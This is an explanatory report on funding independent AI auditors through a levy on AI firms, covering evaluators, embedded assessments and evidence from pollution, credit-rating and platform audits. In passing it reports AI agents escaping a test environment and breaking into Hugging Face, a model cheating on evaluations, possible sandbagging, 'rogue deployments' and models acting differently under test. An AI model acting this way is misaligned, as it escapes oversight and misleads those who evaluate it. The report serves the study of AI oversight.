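# Funding independent AI auditors through a tax on AI firms

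## Who audits AI companies, and who pays for it today?

Independent AI auditors are outside organisations that test AI systems or review how AI companies handle safety. Donors, investors and the AI companies themselves pay for most of this work today, and a few government institutes do some testing of their own. Under the proposed tax, the law would require AI companies to pay into a fund they do not control, and whoever ran the fund would choose and pay the auditors.

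The companies in question are mostly frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few others that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders have tested their models for several years, largely because the companies agreed to let them.

A third-party evaluation is any testing of an AI system, or review of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation other than the developer. An audit is a third-party evaluation that checks a developer against stated criteria and ends in a formal finding, much as a financial audit ends in an opinion on the accounts. Very few third-party evaluations of AI are audits, partly because there is little agreement on the criteria.

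### What an outside evaluator does

The most familiar task is finding out what a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit mentioned most often in this field, estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long stretches, its tendency to scheme and deceive, its usefulness in planning laboratory experiments and its skill at hacking.

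Such tests are harder to trust than a school exam because a model might do badly on purpose. METR used an AI system to read through GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. It reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but that it caught the model cheating in many cases. METR then gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters that could have made the results misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence, so its assurance rested partly on what the company told it.

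Evaluators also check safeguards, which are the monitors, filters and access rules meant to stop a capable model from doing damage. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. In such a test, the evaluator plays the attacker to see whether harmful behaviour would go undetected.

An outsider with enough access could also check whether a company's staff followed its own safety policy. Frontier developers publish these policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to set out the tests they will run and the precautions they will take. This kind of check comes closest to an audit in the strict sense, and it seems to be rare. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reviewed the four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 and found that none of them covered whether the company had followed its own rules.

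Finally, evaluators investigate incidents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from outside METR to investigate. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reported that the three were initially invited for two days on site, then invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

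Evaluators need staff, computing power and access, and can run short of any of them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. Evaluators need computing power because they may have to run an expensive model through many long tasks, often several times. They also need access to the model before its release, the records of its training and use, the source code around it, and the people who built it.

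Funding lets auditors hire staff and buy computing power, but it doesn't give them access to a company that refuses it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen public evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer, and the three without any company involvement all dealt with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR needed access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how those companies use them. It concluded, in its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge. No outsider could have reached that finding from the released products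 alone. However well funded they are, auditors would still need companies to grant access voluntarily or a law that requires it.

### What a public charge could buy

The debate over a levy often runs together three quite different purchases.

One expense is the audits themselves, which require salaries and computing power for a team to examine a particular company's models and report on them. This expense grows with the number of developers and how often they release models, and someone has to decide which auditor examines which company. Who pays matters most here, because the findings can stop the audited company from launching a product.

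A charge could instead pay for a body that supervises auditors. This body would set the criteria, decide who is fit to audit, check samples of their work and remove bad auditors. It would not need to test models itself, and it would probably cost far less than the audits. Companies could still hire and pay their own auditors, but only from an approved list. Evaluators have taken only modest steps themselves so far. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should operate. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce promised to use the standard to document the conditions of its own work. This documentation lets readers see how constrained an evaluator was, but it doesn't give anyone the power to change those constraints.

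Open research on how to evaluate AI is a separate expense. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the field lacks good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. A bigger budget for that audit would have paid for more days and more readers, but it would not have produced a method that nobody had invented. Methods also become outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user with a question would, which is a poor way to study an agent that works for hours with software tools. Since everyone can use a published method, no single company or auditor has much reason to pay for developing one.

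A reader could favour a levy to fund research, audits or supervision but oppose it for another of the three. Research can proceed with limited access to companies, so it would be easier to continue than audits if the industry were hostile. A supervisor needs legal powers more than money. An estimate of how much a levy must raise is of little use unless it specifies which of the three the levy would fund.

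The vocabulary of public money also needs some care, because people use "tax" loosely for several arrangements with different consequences.

- A tax is a compulsory payment into the government's general budget, with no tie to any particular service. The sales tax on a pair of shoes may end up paying for roads, schools or soldiers.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms of one industry, and the law reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose. A city might charge every hotel a small sum per occupied room and have to spend the money on promoting tourism.
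- A user fee is a charge that a regulator collects from the firms it oversees to cover the cost of overseeing them. A restaurant that pays the health department for the yearly inspection of its kitchen is paying a user fee.
- An appropriation is money that a legislature grants from general taxation, usually year by year. The town library lives on one, and has to hope that the council feels generous again next spring.
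- A grant is money that a government or foundation gives for a purpose without expecting it back, such as a foundation's gift to a food bank for a refrigerated van.

The proposed "tax on AI firms" is a levy. The law would reserve the money for audits, which economists call earmarking. The proceeds would normally go into a pooled fund, which combines money from several firms so that no firm directly pays its own auditor. A fund administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the auditors. The opposite arrangement is auditee-pays, in which the company chooses and pays its own auditor. A user fee is between the two, because the industry pays the regulator for the regulator's own work, and outside auditors receive money only if the regulator hires them.

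### Donors, investors and clients

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator funded by donations. In October 2024 it announced that the Audacious Project, a donors' collaborative, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to build tests for dangerous AI capabilities (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). About $17 million of that was for METR. CNBC reported that METR's tax filing for 2024 showed total contributions of $13.6 million. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

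Those last two figures measure different things, so they don't show a fivefold rise in income. The $13.6 million is one year's contributions, while the $71 million is a total of promises, which donors often spread over several years. METR's share of the Audacious award alone was larger than all the contributions it reported for the year it announced the award. METR is certainly much richer than it was, but it is harder to tell from these numbers how much it can spend each year, or for how many years. The surge also came in a year when AI safety was almost always in the news, and donors may not stay as interested.

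METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations of frontier models, and it told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that it takes no funding from frontier developers. It does accept help in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for the evaluations. This is a much smaller dependence than a fee would be. Still, free use of the most expensive models in the world is worth something, and a developer could withdraw it. (Critics have also pointed to personal ties between METR's people and the companies, which raise a separate problem from money.)

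Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme against the people who built them. In a December 2024 update, Apollo Research (2024) told its supporters that it was already working with the British government's AI institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting work with Amazon and Microsoft. In most industries, an organisation with those clients would fund itself through fees, but Apollo was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. It was nonetheless growing by the middle of 2026, when *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office in Washington and more hiring later in the year. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.

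Some evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI compensates outside testers with funding or subsidised computing power, according to a summary of its rules on the blog of Stan Ventures, a marketing company. This account is second-hand, but the part about computing power is consistent with what METR and Transluce have disclosed about their own arrangements. Large contractors routinely work for paying clients. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its customers, and the consulting firm Accenture has now entered the business on a much larger scale than the nonprofits.

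Investors are also funding evaluators. Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, to measure how well models perform in particular industries. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round in August. With venture capital, an evaluator doesn't have to raise donations every year, but it takes on owners who expect a return, so it has to sell something. There are obvious buyers for measurements of how well a model does legal or financial work, but it is less clear who, other than a public body or an insurer, would buy an unwelcome finding about a model's tendency to deceive.

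The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that tries to build the market for audits and argues for independent audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage launched it after seven years of policy research at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, in The Decoder, reported that by its launch in January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, employees of leading AI companies giving their own money, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator.

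Alongside the launch, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly describes present practice, with limited testing and restricted access. Level 4 would give assurance strong enough for a treaty between states. Brundage complains that companies now "kind of write their own rules", since nothing forces them to work with outsiders. He expects insurers and large corporate customers to start demanding audits even if governments do not.

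By late summer 2026, the AI auditing field consisted of scattered groups of a few dozen people each, funded mostly by donations. AI companies then asked for much more.

### The turn to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to bring embedded evaluators into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, a voluntary White House accord encouraged companies to take on an outside auditor or evaluator.

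Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave in line with human values, and test the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, almost fifteen times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

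Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and added, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." It said it was paying in the meantime because the work is important and urgent. Although a company loses little by endorsing a fund that does not exist, this is an unusual concession from a firm signing such a contract, and it makes it harder for Anthropic to object in principle if a legislature later proposes a pooled fund.

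Accenture was already in business with Anthropic when it was chosen as an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on its Claude models for approximately 30,000 Accenture professionals. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore has a commercial interest in the success of the products it evaluates, beyond the fee. A pooled fund would address the conflict of interest created by the fee, but not the one created by the rest of the relationship, unless the fund's administrator refused to assign Accenture to Anthropic.

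Anthropic also said it was discussing pilots of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors, and prompted calls for regulation. An evaluator that the company doesn't pay can evidently still get access and publish uncomfortable findings.

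OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

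The four arrangements differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The scope of a further METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

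Transluce published its terms in the most detail. Its staff get access for six weeks from early December to a handful of OpenAI's models, at least one of them internal, and to many of OpenAI's own test records. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member, decides whether to grant any request for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information before publication. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it keeps editorial control of the report, can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give a full version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

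Transluce itself said that none of this is employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The deeper relationships are a promise, but it is true that no standards exist, as Anthropic had also said of its own arrangement in September.

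Payment explains little of the shortfall in independence. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, and METR accepts none for work of this kind, yet OpenAI still picked the assessors and limited what they could see. OpenAI provides computing power and desks, but because both groups refuse its money, their donors pay the other costs of inspecting a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars.

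## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Payment isn't the only thing that limits an auditor, but if auditors reported the same findings whoever paid them, there would be little point in replacing AI firms' fees with a fund financed by a levy. Researchers have studied the effect of who pays mostly in other industries, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### How a client's money could soften a finding

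Suppose a company hires an auditor, and the auditor finds a serious fault. The company usually can't order the auditor to change its report, but it can hire someone else next year. Auditors know this before they start work, so they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers them a bribe. A firm with a reputation for leniency will also tend to win more clients.

The auditor also suffers little of the harm when it passes a firm that should have failed. If it passes a factory that is poisoning a river, the people downstream get sick, but the auditor loses something only if somebody discovers that its report was wrong.

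A rough way to put this is to compare two sums. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, and q the extra chance of losing that client if it reports the fault. Let p be the chance that a false pass comes to light, and L what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other business. An auditor that cares only about money will pass the client when

qV > pL

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth $10 million to the auditor and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. The honest report then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false pass has a 2% chance of coming to light and would then cost the auditor $100 million, its average cost is only $2 million. This comparison leaves out harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes the auditor pay for it, which would raise the $100 million figure.

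Auditors can be biased without intending it, even though most presumably care about more than money. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they want to.

Paying auditors from a pooled fund does not change their incentives much by itself. If the company still chooses its auditor, an auditor that reports honestly is still likely to lose the job, and losing income from the fund is little different from losing income from the company. The fund therefore has to come with some limit on the company's power to choose.

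### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a package of this kind in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

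The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. The plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

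Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them, 233, under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
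3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

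Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the re-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with fresh measurements under both systems.

Audits under the old system were about as unreliable as people had suspected. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some plants were far cleaner than the auditors reported, which would be consistent with readings being made up rather than measured. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

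The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where invented readings tended to cluster.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The result also suggests that auditors overcome any psychological attachment to their clients fairly quickly when the incentives change.

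About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). Almost all of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, gives a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which is a broader claim than the paper supports.

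The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, and they did not necessarily get down to the limit. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of the cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those less than one and a half times over. A truthful report changed a plant's behaviour when the report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

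The average reduction in pollution also depends somewhat on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. The finding about auditors' honesty is more robust than the finding about pollution.

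### Was it the pool?

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pool, because Duflo and colleagues made all four changes at once. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would do much alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whoever pays. If auditors are assigned at random but don't get a decent fixed fee, they can't afford to take the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or secretly hand it back to the plant.

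There is limited evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and re-checking. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through 2009. The comparison group showed no such jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a re-checker had recently visited one of their clients there. Neither result comes from random assignment, so something else could explain them, but both suggest that checking and rewards mattered, rather than the source of the money.

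The pool also paid nearly twice the average market price, so the experiment changed how much auditors earned as well as who paid them. A fund that paid the market price would probably not have improved audit quality.

The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, so the factories didn't pay a levy. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how to spend a fund but almost none about whether collecting the money from the industry causes problems of its own.

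Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the original study. Under that version, auditors receive a predetermined fee, and academic auditors re-check their work. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say, and the plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL gives no figures on whether false readings have fallen across the state since then. India's national government introduced its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes them as a system of self-compliance backed by independent verification. These rules, too, allocate auditors at random, according to the legal site TaxTMI.

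Indian officials have therefore firmly kept the assignment of auditors to plants, but it is less clear whether they have kept the central pool. If they could have only one, assignment seems the right priority, because a plant has little influence over an auditor that it didn't choose, can't dismiss and pays a fixed price.

### When the rating agencies changed who paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers (the companies selling the bonds) in 1970, and its rival S&P followed in July 1974. For four years, issuers were paying Moody's to rate the same bonds that investors were paying S&P to rate.

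*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category and no longer differed from Moody's. This rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which was worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

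S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond probably brought in higher fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in S&P's methods should have affected its ratings of other bonds too.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that issuers' fees bought them inflated ratings. Moody's was charging issuers throughout the period, so the comparison shows only that S&P's ratings moved closer to those of an issuer-paid rival. That doesn't mean they became less accurate, since S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low.

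Charging issuers gives a rating agency a closer economic tie to the companies it rates. Critics see this as a threat to the agency's independence, but it might also improve the agency's information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. This suggests that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found reflected better information.

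Both could be partly right, since an issuer that pays more may share more information and also expect a more lenient rating. But defaults are a better test of a rating than a competitor's agreement, so Bonsall's result deserves at least as much weight. It also suggests a problem for supporters of a levy, because the company usually holds the information its auditor needs and may share less if it doesn't pay the auditor itself.

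Later comparisons are less favorable to issuer-paid agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of the complex debt products behind the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that won the business, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

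Rating agencies paid by investors also have conflicts of interest. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to look safe, and an agency that depends on investors' fees may rate it too favourably. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings favoured the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated as a group.

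Ownership can matter too. Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies more generously than S&P did when those two shareholders held important stakes in them, and more generously still when the stakes were larger or older. Changing who paid for the ratings would not have removed this conflict of interest.

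Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but he disputes that removing this incentive would make ratings accurate. This is a fair objection to any scheme that only removes the client's influence. An agency with no reason to inflate ratings may still have no particular reason to work hard, which is presumably why the Gujarat researchers added re-checks and bonuses.

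### Enron and its auditor

Enron is the best-known auditing scandal, and its lesson is more complicated than people usually think. The company, an American energy trader, used partnerships to keep debts and losses off its books. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

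In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other services. Each payment created a separate conflict of interest. The audit fee gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron as an audit client. The other fees gave Andersen more to lose if it annoyed Enron's managers, who could withdraw that work without the embarrassment of dismissing their auditor. A pooled fund would have replaced only the audit fee.

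Congress addressed the second conflict in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The act also put auditors under a new oversight board, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea.

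One case can't show how much either conflict mattered. Andersen might have missed or excused the same accounting even if the client had bought only an audit, or if a neutral party had paid for it.

### Why many paid auditors are honest anyway

Andersen's collapse also supports the other side of the argument, because a firm with thousands of clients lost nearly all of them over its conduct with one. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies between 1997 and 2007, describes in a footnote the argument that the agencies' whole business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. In the terms used earlier, L is enormous. The same footnote adds that several studies have nonetheless found that who pays affects the level of ratings.

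In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, presumably because a few plants wanted a credible report. The effect was plainly too weak to keep auditors honest across the whole market.

Legal and professional penalties also restrain auditors. Investors can sue an auditor for negligence, regulators can fine it, and accountants can lose their licences. These penalties work best when bad audits are likely to be discovered, because even a large fine has a small expected cost if the auditor is very unlikely to receive it.

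Accounting researchers have also looked for a direct link between fees and quality, but have not found a simple one. Reynolds and Francis (2000) found that the large accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that mattered more to the local office. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that auditors who earned more from a troubled company, in either audit or consulting fees, were less willing to warn that it might fail. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors, but fewer at companies that paid higher audit fees.

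A high audit fee can mean that the auditor depends on the client, which would lower audit quality, or that it worked more hours, which would raise it. More importantly, the studies compare larger fees with smaller ones, all paid by the client. They can't show what would happen if the client stopped paying the auditor, as it would under a levy.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* raises a further objection from economic theory, arguing that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably done more to distort them than who pays for them. When a rating decides how much capital a bank must hold, people want the grade more than the information. The same could happen to any audit that the law requires for market entry, including one funded by a levy.

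### Platforms that hire their own auditors

The closest thing to a compulsory audit of AI systems is the one required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Every year, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who checks its compliance with many obligations, including some on recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what each user sees.

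Most of these audits have ended in negative reports. In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms received one, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, 19 of 23 did, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. (All three work for KPMG, which audits platforms under the act.) Failing a single obligation seems to have been enough for a negative report. The share of obligations that received a negative opinion fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, which could mean that platforms complied better or that auditors became more lenient.

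The auditors were more willing to fail a client on a rule with a clear answer than on one that called for judgment. The act's most important and least precise duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights and public debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only one platform, X, received any negative opinion on this duty. For the other platforms, the auditors mostly checked that the company had a documented process for assessing risk.

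The contracts help explain why. Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the text of the act as its criteria and added management's own definitions where available. For example, Facebook took "timely" in one provision to mean within 72 hours. Such an audit checks whether a company complies with its own reading of the law.

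EY also reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. EY gave no assurance on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar exclusions for other platforms. Holznagel thought the law gave auditors no right to skip provisions under investigation, and that an audit would be most useful for those provisions.

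By contrast, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions, some of them negative, on the provisions under investigation and documented particular gaps. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to hold back during investigations. BDO gave no conclusion on the provisions the Commission was investigating.

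X's change of auditor illustrates the incentive argument, though Albert infers X's motive from the sequence of events. Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some EU laws require them to. But only two of the 19 original platforms changed auditors, and one of them was X, which had received the harshest audit. X was paying FTI when FTI wrote its critical report, so payment did not prevent an honest finding, but X was still free to make sure that FTI would not write the next report.

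It is hard to say how much of the auditors' caution came from being paid by the platforms. According to *DSA Audits*, from the DSA Observatory, most of the firms come from financial and sustainability auditing and lack shared benchmarks for judging platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth where AI was involved. The auditors relied on techniques suited to stable systems like accounting ledgers, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. The paper mentions financial dependence on the platforms as a risk, but its evidence is mainly about methods. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), which covers all 19 first-round reports, also describes serious difficulty in verifying platforms' disclosures about themselves.

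No platform in Europe has an auditor that somebody else chose and paid, so these audits can't be compared with independent ones. A better-paid, fully independent firm using the same methods might have missed most of the same problems.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Nobody seems to have compared AI evaluators paid by developers with similar evaluators paid by someone else. The literature on AI mostly argues from incentives. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, for example, objects that under most current proposals developers would select and pay the private organisations that certify them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees.

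The temptation to be lenient is probably stronger for AI auditors than it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat, who could look for work at hundreds of other factories if they lost one. An auditor of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, all of whom would hear about a harsh report. A single contract can also be enormous, as Accenture's with Anthropic is. And unless the law requires an audit, a developer that dislikes its auditor can dismiss it without hiring another.

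The remedies from Gujarat would be harder to apply to AI, however. There, a second team could take another sample from the same pipe and compare the two numbers. Repeating a test is easy with AI, since a model, unlike a factory's waste water, can stay exactly the same between tests. Two teams that run the same questions on the same version should get similar scores. But no instrument gives the true value of a model's tendency to deceive. Two competent teams may use different methods and disagree in good faith, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Without a known correct answer, a fund would struggle to pay auditors a bonus for accuracy.

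This also weakens the reassuring evidence about reputation. Investors can see which bonds default, so over the years they can learn which agency's ratings to trust, and Bonsall could check the agencies' predictions against what happened. An AI auditor might wrongly approve several models before one of them did any visible damage, or the damage might never be traceable to the fault it missed. Unless the damage was seen and traced, the auditor's record would look the same as a careful auditor's. The studies of accounting fees come from a profession with detailed standards, licences and a long history of lawsuits, and AI auditing has very little of that so far.

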